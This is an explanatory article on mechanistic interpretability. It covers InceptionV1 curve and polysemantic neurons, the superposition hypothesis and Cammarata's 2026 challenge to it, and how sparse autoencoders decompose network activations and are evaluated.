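# Following sparse autoencoder features through a neural network, and whether the network is still a black box

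## What makes a neural network a black box?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture as input and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list, usually the thousand classes of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights. It runs labelled pictures through the network and adjusts the weights a little each time so that the right class scores higher. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what computation the trained weights perform.

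Anyone who has a copy of a neural network can read its weights from a file and, with a few lines of code, print its activations, which are the numbers it computes at each step as it processes an input. The arithmetic that links them is mostly multiplication and addition. None of this explains why the network gives a particular answer. Anthropic wrote in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* that researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly but do not know why those operations result in the behaviour they see. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared finding out to recovering readable source code from a program's compiled binary.

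The gap matters because a network can be right for an unexpected reason. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) cites research in which image models recognised elephants by the texture of their hide rather than their shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A classifier that relies on fingers can score well on a test set where many of the fish are also held by anglers, and neither its accuracy nor a printout of its weights would reveal that it was using the fingers.

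A classifier on one's own disk is a black box in the sense that every number inside it is visible but there is still no explanation of how it works. In engineering, the phrase usually means a device that can be tested only from outside, which does not describe such a classifier. AI safety work still uses the engineering sense too. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) uses "black-box methods" to mean monitoring that reads only a model's outputs and written reasoning.

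### From pixels to a class

The older type of image classifier is the convolutional neural network, or CNN. Its neurons are arranged in layers, and each neuron computes a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer. In InceptionV1, a much-studied CNN with roughly ten thousand neurons, a function called ReLU then turns any negative result into zero. The sum covers only a small window, for instance five positions by five, and the network applies the same weights across the whole picture, so a neuron that responds to a curve in the centre also responds to it in a corner.

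In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and found that they could read some of its weights directly. A neuron for curves of one orientation has positive weights from simpler curve neurons of similar orientation, arranged along the curve, and negative weights from curve neurons of the opposite orientation. Several layers later, a neuron for cars responds to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom.

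*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced vision transformers, which do not use a sliding window. The smallest standard version, ViT-Base, has 86 million weights and twelve layers. In training it receives pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. With patches 16 pixels wide, it divides each picture into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch consists of 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels in three colours), which a learned linear map turns into a vector that also happens to have 768 entries. The network then adds a learned vector for the patch's position in the grid, since nothing else would mark where the patch came from. The result is a patch token. Along with the 196 patch tokens, the network includes a class token, which starts out the same for every picture and belongs to no patch.

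Using patches saves computation. In a transformer, every token can use information from every other, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. Treating each of the 50,176 pixels as a token would produce about 2.5 billion pairs, compared with 38,809 for 197 tokens.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. From each token it computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value; it compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens, turns the results into proportions that add up to one, and returns the values mixed in those proportions. ViT-Base does this twelve times in parallel in every layer, with different weights, and each of the twelve is an attention head. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) then works on each token alone. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a smooth relative of ReLU to each,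 and maps the result back to 768. If $z_{\ell}$ stands for the tokens after layer $\ell$, and LN for a step that rescales each vector to a standard size, the whole layer is

$$z'_{\ell} = \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_{\ell} = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_{\ell})) + z'_{\ell}.$$

The plus signs mean that each of the two parts reads a token's current vector and adds to it, rather than overwriting it. After five layers, a patch token is its starting vector plus ten additions. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) follows earlier work in describing it as a "communication channel", because every part of every layer reads from it and writes to it.

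At the end, the network discards the patch tokens and computes the class scores from the class token alone, so any useful information in the patches must reach the class token through attention. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) gives the example of a cat picture, where the class token should draw on the patches that show the head, tail and whiskers.

A patch token is therefore only loosely tied to its patch. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each attention head reaches, and found that some heads attend to most of the image even in the lowest layers. By the middle of the network, the vector at a patch of blue sky may well carry information about the aeroplane three patches away. Any part of the network described as responding to a patch is responding to this mixed vector.

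### Neurons, directions and superposition

In a vision transformer, the neurons are the units in the middle of each MLP block. ViT-Base has 3,072 per block and 36,864 in all. Each produces an activation for every token, so a single photograph yields about 7.3 million neuron activations. A neuron's input weights determine when it is active. Shone and Dunlap (2026) note that its whole contribution is one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation and added to the residual stream. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studies language models built from the same kind of block.

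The activations of a layer with $n$ neurons define a point in a space with $n$ axes, one per neuron. Any weighted combination of neurons is a direction in that space. For example, if two neurons have activations 3 and 4, the activity along the direction that weights them 0.6 and 0.8 is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. There is some reason to look at neurons first, because the network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which sets their axes apart from all other directions. The 768 coordinates of the residual stream are not set apart in this way.

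Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If every neuron were monosemantic, responding to only one recognisable thing, understanding the network would be long but routine work. Polysemantic neurons make connections hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that a link between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 links that nobody can consider separately.

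The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. A network could therefore store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons. Activity along one direction would then register faintly along others, but this interference does little harm if few concepts are present in any one input. Elhage and colleagues tested the idea in a small artificial network that had to pass five quantities through two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important quantities when all five were usually active, but represented more than two when they were rarely active. They also warned that it was very unclear what carries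 over to real networks. If the hypothesis holds for real networks, the neuron is the wrong unit of study. Many researchers therefore turned to learned directions, especially features, which are the entries in a dictionary learned from a layer's activations by a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. A network might have no more concepts than neurons but represent them along directions that don't match individual neurons. Its neurons would then look mixed without superposition. Cammarata and Olah first described superposition in InceptionV1, but in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that it was the wrong explanation for that network's mixed neurons.

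### Four things "no longer a black box" can mean

Whichever unit researchers choose, saying that a model is no longer a black box can mean several different claims, some much stronger than others. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet can illustrate all of these claims.

The weakest claim is a naming claim, that some parts inside the model have a short description of when they are active. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* gives many such descriptions for features in the residual stream. One feature in the fifth layer is active on the foreheads of different animals. Another, at the very start of the model, responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner sits squarely within a patch. To test a name, one looks at pictures that weren't used to choose it, and the name fails if the feature is also active on things the name leaves out. A few good names are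 enough to make the claim true, but a feature could be active on every forehead in ImageNet and still have no influence on any class score.

A tracing claim adds causes and effects for a given input. For a photograph of a fish that the model has labelled correctly, the researcher states which earlier parts of the network made a certain feature active and what that feature changed further on, through to the score for "fish". The result is a circuit, a graph of features or neurons and the connections between them. To test it, researchers remove a feature or reset it to a typical value (ablation), run the rest of the network, and check whether the later features and the score change as the circuit predicts. If ablating a feature for fingers lowers the fish score, the fingers contributed to the score for that photograph, but the model may have relied on the scales in another. *A Toy Model of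 Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) distinguishes graphs that describe why a model behaves as it does on a specific example from an analysis that lets one reason about the model more broadly, and describes getting from one to the other as a central difficulty.

That broader analysis is what a coverage claim asserts: the account takes in nearly everything the model does, across its inputs. "Nearly everything" has to hold twice over, for the share of the computation explained in each picture and for the share of pictures explained. The usual measure of the share within a picture is faithfulness. Let $m$ be the model's score for the class in question; then

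$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})},$$

where "nothing" means that every part has been reset. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone gives the full score, and 0 that it does no better than an empty model. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports averages of this kind over 1,500 ImageNet photographs. Even a perfect average would fall short of coverage if each photograph needed a circuit of its own, because 1,500 separate circuits do not add up to one account of the classifier. The parts in the circuit also need names that hold. A faithful graph of features that nobody can describe has only made the black box smaller.

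In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) set three tests for a good decomposition, which roughly correspond to naming, tracing and coverage: one can interpret when each feature is active, one can interpret its downstream effects, and the features explain a significant portion of what the layer does. The third test is weaker than coverage, which requires the features to explain nearly everything, so a result can pass all three tests without supporting a coverage claim.

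An assurance claim covers inputs that nobody has tried. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal, such as closer control. Assurance requires the ability to predict. Someone who had it for the fish classifier could predict the model's answer for a trout on ice at a market stall, with no hand in sight, and could say which pictures without any fish it would label "fish". Full coverage of ImageNet would not guarantee this ability, because an unfamiliar picture can activate parts of the network, or combinations of parts, that no ImageNet photograph activated. The claim can be limited to a stated range of inputs, such as photographs taken in daylight by a particular camera, but it must hold for every picture in that range,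 including those no one has looked at.

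## Does any neuron fire for only one kind of image patch?

A neuron's name is easiest to test in a convolutional network, because each activation depends only on the pixels in one piece of the picture. Layer 3b of InceptionV1, an early layer with 480 neurons, covers each photograph with a grid of 28 by 28 positions, so every neuron produces 784 activations per photograph. The pixels that can affect one of these activations make up the neuron's receptive field at that position. The neuron fires there if its weighted sum is above zero. Researchers often look at the sum before ReLU as well, because it shows how close an inactive neuron was to firing.

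### How a neuron gets its name

The quickest way to check is to run the network over ImageNet and collect the crops that activate a neuron most. If they all show wheels, researchers call it a wheel neuron. But the thousands of crops that activate the neuron less may show other things, and the top few may share something besides wheels, such as asphalt.

Sampling crops at random from every level of activation covers the weaker activations. Researchers make their own images to test whether the neuron responds to wheels or to asphalt. They can draw synthetic stimuli, such as a circle with spokes on a plain background, and vary one property at a time. They can also start from noise and have an optimiser adjust the pixels to maximise the activation. Olah and colleagues argue that an optimised image establishes a causal link, because the optimiser added everything in it to make the neuron fire.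 However, such an image is an extreme case, and the neuron may behave differently on ordinary photographs.

All of this takes a person's time. Bau and colleagues automated the naming in *Network Dissection* (2017), using a collection of pictures called Broden in which people had marked the regions that show particular colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each neuron $k$ they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. If $M_k(x)$ is the region of picture $x$ where the neuron exceeds its threshold, and $L_c(x)$ the region that people labelled as concept $c$, the score is the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area, over the whole collection:

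$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

The method gives each neuron the label with the highest score. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron may detect several concepts, of which the method keeps only the top one, and that a neuron that detects something missing from Broden will score badly. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) adds that labelled regions and activations match only to about 30%. It also points out that overlap does not establish whether the network uses the neuron for that concept, which would have to be tested by removing the neuron.

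The term "wheel neuron" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the neuron fires only for wheels, or that it fires for every wheel. The invented counts below are for 10,000 patches, of which 200 show a wheel.

| | Wheel patches that fire it (of 200) | Other patches that fire it (of 9,800) | Share of firings that are wheels | Share of wheels that fire it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 40 | 0 | 100% | 20% |
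| Neuron B | 190 | 310 | 38% | 95% |
| Neuron B, strong firing only | 60 | 2 | 97% | 30% |

Neuron A fires only for wheel patches, but it misses four in five of them. Neuron B catches nearly every wheel, though most of the patches that fire it show something else. Anyone who looked only at the crops that fire B most strongly would take it for a nearly pure wheel neuron. Precision is the share of a neuron's firings that are wheels, and recall is the share of wheels that fire it. An overlap score combines the two by dividing the area that is both wheel and firing by the area that is either. Counting each patch as one unit of area, A scores 40/200, or 0.20, and the less pure B scores higher, at 190/510, or 0.37.

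### The curve neurons of InceptionV1

Ten neurons in layer 3b are the best-tested candidates for neurons that respond to only one thing. Each fires for curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at a particular orientation. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) describe spending months studying these neurons, though they had expected the work to take a week. They spent much of that time on a single neuron, 3b:379 (number 379 in layer 3b).

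This neuron fires in 11% of cases, usually weakly. Network Dissection's threshold would discard roughly 95% of those firings, so the researchers sampled crops from the whole range. The strongest activations came from clean curves in the preferred orientation, and weak ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. When the neuron's weighted sum of inputs was near zero, the crop mostly showed straight lines or had no curves. Curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation pushed the sum furthest below zero.

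Many of the crops that activate 3b:379 most strongly show clocks, so it might be a clock neuron. But its sum before ReLU is a linear function of the previous layer's activations, so the authors could multiply each activation by its weight, and they found that the curves had pushed the neuron up. Images optimised to activate the neuron also showed curves every time, even when the authors rewarded the optimiser for variety.

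Cammarata then sorted more than 800 crops by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated pictures. Where the neuron fired strongly, the crops were reliably curves. At weaker activations, they were more mixed. If each crop counts in proportion to its activation, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's total output. Cammarata and his coauthors attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. When they checked what had activated the neuron on "unrelated" crops, they found that many contained faint curves Cammarata had overlooked. Their explanation may well be right, but he was the only labeller, and someone else should check the apparent counterexamples that were later reinterpreted as curves.

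The paper gives no figure for recall, the share of curves that make the neuron fire. The neuron fires strongly so rarely that most crops labelled as curves were among the many cases where it fired weakly or not at all. Labelling errors in that huge group would dominate any estimate of recall.

Using drawn curves avoided the rarity problem. The most effective ones raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Radius had little effect, and colour and lighting had almost none. Drawn angles also activated the neuron when one side lay along its preferred curve, though it responded more as the corner became rounder. Straight edges had some effect within a narrow range of orientations. Some barely visible changes to a drawn curve shifted the activation by several standard deviations, so "curve neuron" is a fair description but doesn't precisely predict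 the activation.

More evidence comes from the weights. For *Curve Circuits* (2021), researchers built an artificial network by hand from the algorithm they had read in InceptionV1, and its curve neurons responded to drawn curves much as InceptionV1's own do. This would probably not have worked if their description of the algorithm were badly wrong. Even so, Olah and colleagues did not rule out some rare second stimulus. On this evidence, 3b:379 fires strongly for one kind of patch and weakly for several related kinds, such as edges and angles. The researchers regard these weaker responses as an extension of the same algorithm rather than a second function.

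Neurons are harder to name one layer later. Neuron 4a:406 appeared to respond to upward-facing curves and to curves at two other angles, so it seemed to do several things. Photographs then showed that one name fit all of these responses, because the neuron was detecting the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The polysemantic neuron for cat faces and car fronts, 4e:55, is several layers deeper and also responds to cat legs. In 2020, Olah and colleagues considered whether this neuron, too, detected a single thing that needed a better name, and they said it did not. The optimised images contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and they saw no subtle property that the three shared.

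Olah and colleagues thought they had found how such mixtures arise. The car neuron in layer 4c, which responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, seemed to respond to nothing but cars. They expected the next layer to contain another pure car neuron. Instead, the car signal spread over several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing could not come from difficulty telling them apart. They interpreted it as superposition. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so a later layer could still distinguish them.

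If that reading is right, a dog would activate some of these neurons and a car would activate a particular combination of them, so at least one later neuron should have weights that pick out the car's combination. If none does, the network isn't storing the information for later use.

### Cammarata's reanalysis

Cammarata found the car circuit with Olah in 2019. In his October 2026 essay, he reports that nothing later in the network reads the combination. He says he never saw another circuit of its kind and knows of no other published example. He now attributes the spread of the car signal to ordinary generalisation and composition.

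The journalist 高 (2026) summarises the new explanation in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. Cammarata's team traced gradients through the circuit, ablated parts of it, and concluded that the "dog" neurons respond to any symmetrical object that faces the camera, including a car seen from the front. Their signal feeds both the car circuit and the dog circuit, which can each use the fact that an object is facing forward. ImageNet has far more dogs than cars, so the optimiser kept producing pictures of dogs, and the neurons got their name from those pictures.

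Neuron 4e:55 also has a new name. According to 高, the team kept the optimiser close to the way real photographs activate the network, and also looked at what pushes the neuron furthest below zero. The neuron then appeared to respond positively to a V shape, which is shared by a fox's pointed face, a flame, the spray from a fireboat and the nose of a car. It responded negatively to round things such as balls and wheels.

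This directly contradicts the 2020 description, and the methods from the curve study could settle it. One would draw Vs of many angles and colours, round off the outlines of cats and cars in photographs, and have people who cannot see the activations count how many of the strongly activating crops lack a V. The V explanation would also have to account for the cat legs. Without such counts, it is easy to find a broad name that seems to fit, because V shapes are common and almost any assortment of pictures has something in common if one chooses it after looking. If the V failed these tests, superposition would not be the only remaining explanation. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three others, including a representation composed of parts with no separate direction for each concept.

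Cammarata's other evidence comes from networks he trained himself. The original InceptionV1 has almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer. He finds that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret when he adds now-common architectural improvements and keeps the model size and training data the same. Because the new version is no larger, this counts against the idea that the original network's neurons responded to a mix of things because it had too few of them. He blames problems in the old architecture and says weak tools made them look worse.

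He also varied the amount of room directly by training versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had neurons for specific cars. He found no neurons that combined unrelated things. In a harsher test, he cut layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The network has no residual stream to carry information around that layer, so all the information had to pass through those 10 neurons. All 10 were still interpretable, but they were broader. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten separate curve detectors, and two neurons covered various kinds of circles.

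Legibility in the last layer is a weaker result than it may sound, because neurons one step from the class scores could be expected to resemble classes. Cammarata does describe the improved model as broadly legible throughout. A bigger problem is that the improved model is a different network, so it shows that a model of this size can work without incoherent neurons but doesn't explain the ones in the original. To study those, Cammarata retrained the old architecture and watched its least legible neurons develop. He saw them begin to respond to related things, a pattern he calls recursive generalisation. In one example he gives, a neuron for rapeseed flowers extends to other yellow things, to round things and to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

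Cammarata uses "clean" to mean that the things a neuron responds to are connected in a way one can follow, not that each neuron has one job. The rapeseed neuron would count as clean, though it plainly fires for more than one kind of patch. If his revision holds, it changes the explanation of why different things share a neuron much more than the estimate of how often they do. What a neuron contributes is a separate question from what it responds to. In language models, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

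Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that the essay uses the word "readable" too loosely. One well-documented case of a later neuron detecting cars from the activations of a set of dog neurons would count heavily against the hypothesis. The hypothesis would be much stronger if people outside Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, trained the improved InceptionV1, named its neurons from half of ImageNet and could predict activations on the other half from those names.

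Cammarata also accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. They seem to matter somewhat even in the early layers of InceptionV1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found that some neurons in those layers that nobody could interpret individually help represent interpretable features of a sparse autoencoder.

### Neurons in vision transformers

Researchers have rated the neurons of vision transformers harder to interpret than those of convolutional networks. Cammarata is more optimistic. 高 quotes him as saying that better models tend to be easier to interpret, and that his account holds for transformers as well as for old and new convolutional networks.

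These tests are harder to run on a transformer. Attention mixes information between patches, so neurons have no fixed receptive field. A crop of the patch where a neuron fires is therefore not enough to identify what the neuron responds to, and the overlap between that patch and a labelled region means much less. There is also no natural cutoff between firing and not firing, because the smooth function that replaces ReLU in these models rarely gives exactly zero. Researchers have to pick a threshold, and a higher one can make the same neuron look far purer, as with neuron B.

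## How does a sparse autoencoder split a layer's activity into features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number is the strength of one feature, and each feature has its own learned direction in the layer's activation space. Because the zeros are exact, a feature is clearly either active or inactive, unlike a neuron in a vision transformer. Researchers train the SAE after the network they are studying has finished training, and they don't change that network's weights.

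### From activations to features and back

Researchers first run the network on a large set of inputs and save the vectors it computes at one chosen place, such as the residual stream after the sixth layer. In ViT-Base, each patch token produces a vector $x$ of 768 numbers. Researchers shuffle these vectors so that each training batch contains vectors from many images. The SAE trains on these vectors alone, without labels, class scores or information about what later layers do with them.

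The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes the feature strengths:

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big).$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per feature. Multiplying that row by the centred vector and adding a learned constant gives the feature's raw score. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of the scores to zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from the features that remain:

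$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, a vector of length 1, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a learned starting point shared by all inputs. Training adjusts the rows, directions and constants to reduce the reconstruction error, $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$, averaged over all the saved vectors.

Training has to keep both the reconstruction error and the number of active features small. Otherwise, an SAE with 1,536 features could assign two to each of the 768 coordinates, one for positive values and one for negative, and rebuild every vector perfectly. About half of its features would be active at any time, and they would be no easier to understand than the original numbers.

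The encoder computes all the strengths in one step, so it only approximates the best sparse combination. Finding the best one exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently in general. Bricken and colleagues tried several slower methods and chose the SAE partly because it can handle billions of vectors. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the network itself cannot access. An SAE is built much like an MLP block, so it should have roughly the same power to separate features.

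### A worked case in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and the dictionary has three directions, $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, each of length 1 and 120 degrees from the other two. The dot product of any two is −½. Let the encoder's rows equal the directions, let all the constants be zero, and let $\sigma$ be ReLU.

For the input $2d_1$, the raw scores are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns $2d_1$ exactly. Two dimensions can hold three features in this case because the active feature makes the other two scores negative, and ReLU sets negative scores to zero.

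For the input $d_1 + d_2$, the first two scores are each 1 − ½ = ½, and the third is −1. The decoder returns ½$d_1$ + ½$d_2$, which is half of the input. The missing half has a quarter of the input's squared length, so 25% is unexplained.

A different encoder can recover $d_1 + d_2$ exactly and still recover each direction on its own. The first row is turned and rescaled so that $d_1$ still gets a score of 1 but $d_2$ gets 0, and the second row is changed in the same way to score 1 on $d_2$ and 0 on $d_1$. But the unexplained share of $d_1 + d_3$ rises from 25% to 75%, so the change is only worthwhile if $d_1$ and $d_2$ often occur together and the other pairs rarely do. Bricken and colleagues saw something similar in trained SAEs, where features with similar directions had encoder rows that pointed further apart than the directions themselves.

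A more basic problem is that two numbers cannot determine three strengths. The three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 3, 1 and 1 produce the same vector as 2, 0 and 0. Only a preference for few active features favors 2, 0 and 0 over 3, 1 and 1. An SAE can therefore recover more features than there are dimensions only if few of them are active at once. In 768 dimensions, more features can be active before they interfere much with each other, but the condition still applies.

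### Three ways to keep most features inactive

The SAEs of 2023 used ReLU and added an L1 penalty, which charges for the total strength of the active features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The penalty is easy to train with, but it makes the strengths too small. Take a feature whose true strength is $a$, with no interference from others. The SAE minimises $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, where $f$ is the strength it assigns, and the minimum is at $f = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a strength of 2 shrinks to 1.5, and any strength of 0.5 or less becomes 0. Researchers also have to try several values of $\lambda$ to get the number of active features they want. They have to fix the length of the directions too, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

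Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used TopK instead, which keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. TopK needs no penalty, so the strengths don't shrink, and the number of active features is known in advance. But every token gets the same number of active features, whether it shows blank sky or a crowded street. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, add that a TopK SAE tends to overfit to the $k$ used in training and reconstructs less well if someone later changes it.

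*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU to SAEs, giving each feature its own learned threshold. Scores below the threshold become zero, and scores above it are unchanged. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the number of active features, regardless of their strength. The thresholds are hard to train because moving one slightly usually changes nothing and occasionally switches a feature on or off, so there is no gradient to follow. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate a gradient from the scores that fall in a small window around the threshold. The width of the window is another setting to choose, because the estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide.

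The invented scores below show how the three rules differ. TopK and JumpReLU both keep an average of two features per patch, but distribute them differently across patches.

| Rule | Simple patch, raw scores 3.0, 0.4, 0.3, −0.5 | Busy patch, raw scores 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0 | 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0.2 |
| TopK with $k$ = 2 | 3.0, 0.4, 0, 0 | 2.0, 1.5, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU with thresholds of 1 | 3.0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0 |

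In tests on the language model Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK for the same number of active features, and often slightly better. Compared with Gated SAEs, an earlier design, both produced more features that were active on over 10% of tokens. Such features tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, eliminated them by adding a penalty on features that are active too often. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists thirteen variants of the basic design.

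### How researchers measure an SAE

The width of an SAE is the number of features in its dictionary. A dictionary of 49,152 features for a 768-dimensional layer is 64 times as wide as the layer. It also has about 75 million weights, nearly as many as the whole of ViT-Base. The mean number of features active per token is known as L0. The usual measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained,

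$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum \|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x-\bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation vector. It is 0 for perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that does no better than always returning the average.

Some features stop being active altogether. Gao and colleagues call a feature dead if it has not been active in 10 million tokens. A dead feature contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error provides no gradient to revive it. Without precautions, up to 90% of their features died. Bricken and colleagues had periodically reset dead features to point towards vectors that the SAE reconstructed badly. Gao and colleagues started each encoder row parallel to its feature's direction, and added a training term in which the dead features try to predict the remaining error. In their largest SAE, only 7% of features were dead.

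None of these numbers measures whether the features make sense. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could have a separate direction for every vector, so it would reconstruct perfectly with one active feature per token but reveal no structure. Allowing more active features can also improve reconstruction while making the features worse. Jacquier and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on image embeddings from a vision transformer trained on labelled images. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 increased the explained variance on ImageNet from 78% to 84%. But their monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a feature's most strongly activating images are to one another, fell from 0.35 to 0.16. McDougall and colleagues write that there is still no consensus on a reliable measure of quality.

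### From natural images to language models

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, credit the idea behind SAEs to Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who in the 1990s described small pieces of natural photographs as sums of a few learned elements. In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a 12-layer language model. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on a six-layer language model and found the features considerably more interpretable than neurons.

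Bricken and colleagues, who published their results later that year, had first tried to avoid the need for SAEs by training language models in which few neurons were active at once, but the neurons were still polysemantic. A model with a single neuron illustrates why. Suppose the neuron can only be on or off, and there are four equally likely situations, each with a different correct next word. If the neuron is on in one situation, the model has to split its probability among three words in the others, and its average cross-entropy loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on in two situations, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though there is no superposition. Squared reconstruction error does not necessarily create the same incentive, which is one reason to decompose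 the network after training.

In the main experiment, SAEs were trained on 8 billion activation vectors from a very small language model with one layer and 512 neurons. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features, and most of the analysis used one with 4,096.

One of its features is active on Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. So the feature has high precision, as the curve neurons do when they fire strongly. Its recall is lower because it misses some instances of the prefix "al-", where another Arabic feature is active instead. Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron matched the feature, and the one with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

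Bricken and colleagues chose that example because it was easy to check. For a fairer comparison, one of them, Adam Jermyn, scored how interpretable 162 randomly chosen features and neurons were, without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activation, not only the strongest. The median score out of 14 was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant he could not form a hypothesis about what the neuron represented. Small errors of judgement cannot explain a gap that large, but the result comes from one rater and a one-layer model.

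The automated ratings are harder to interpret. The researchers had the language model Claude describe each feature, then use the description to predict when the feature would be active on new text. Claude's predictions were much better for features than for neurons. However, when the researchers shuffled the small model's weights, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result, the median automated score was even higher than for the trained model's features. Many of the new features were active on just one token, such as "file", so they were easy to describe. An SAE can therefore find describable features that reflect only the data. Jermyn's scores did favour the trained model, partly because they were also based on whether a feature's effect on the output matched its description.

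### Larger dictionaries and open collections

In 2024, two companies applied the method to much larger language models. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million features, of which only 12 million were alive, according to Gao and colleagues. At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, its predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The older measure compares this loss in prediction quality with the loss from setting all the activations to zero, which is so large that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. The same SAE scored 98.2% on that measure.

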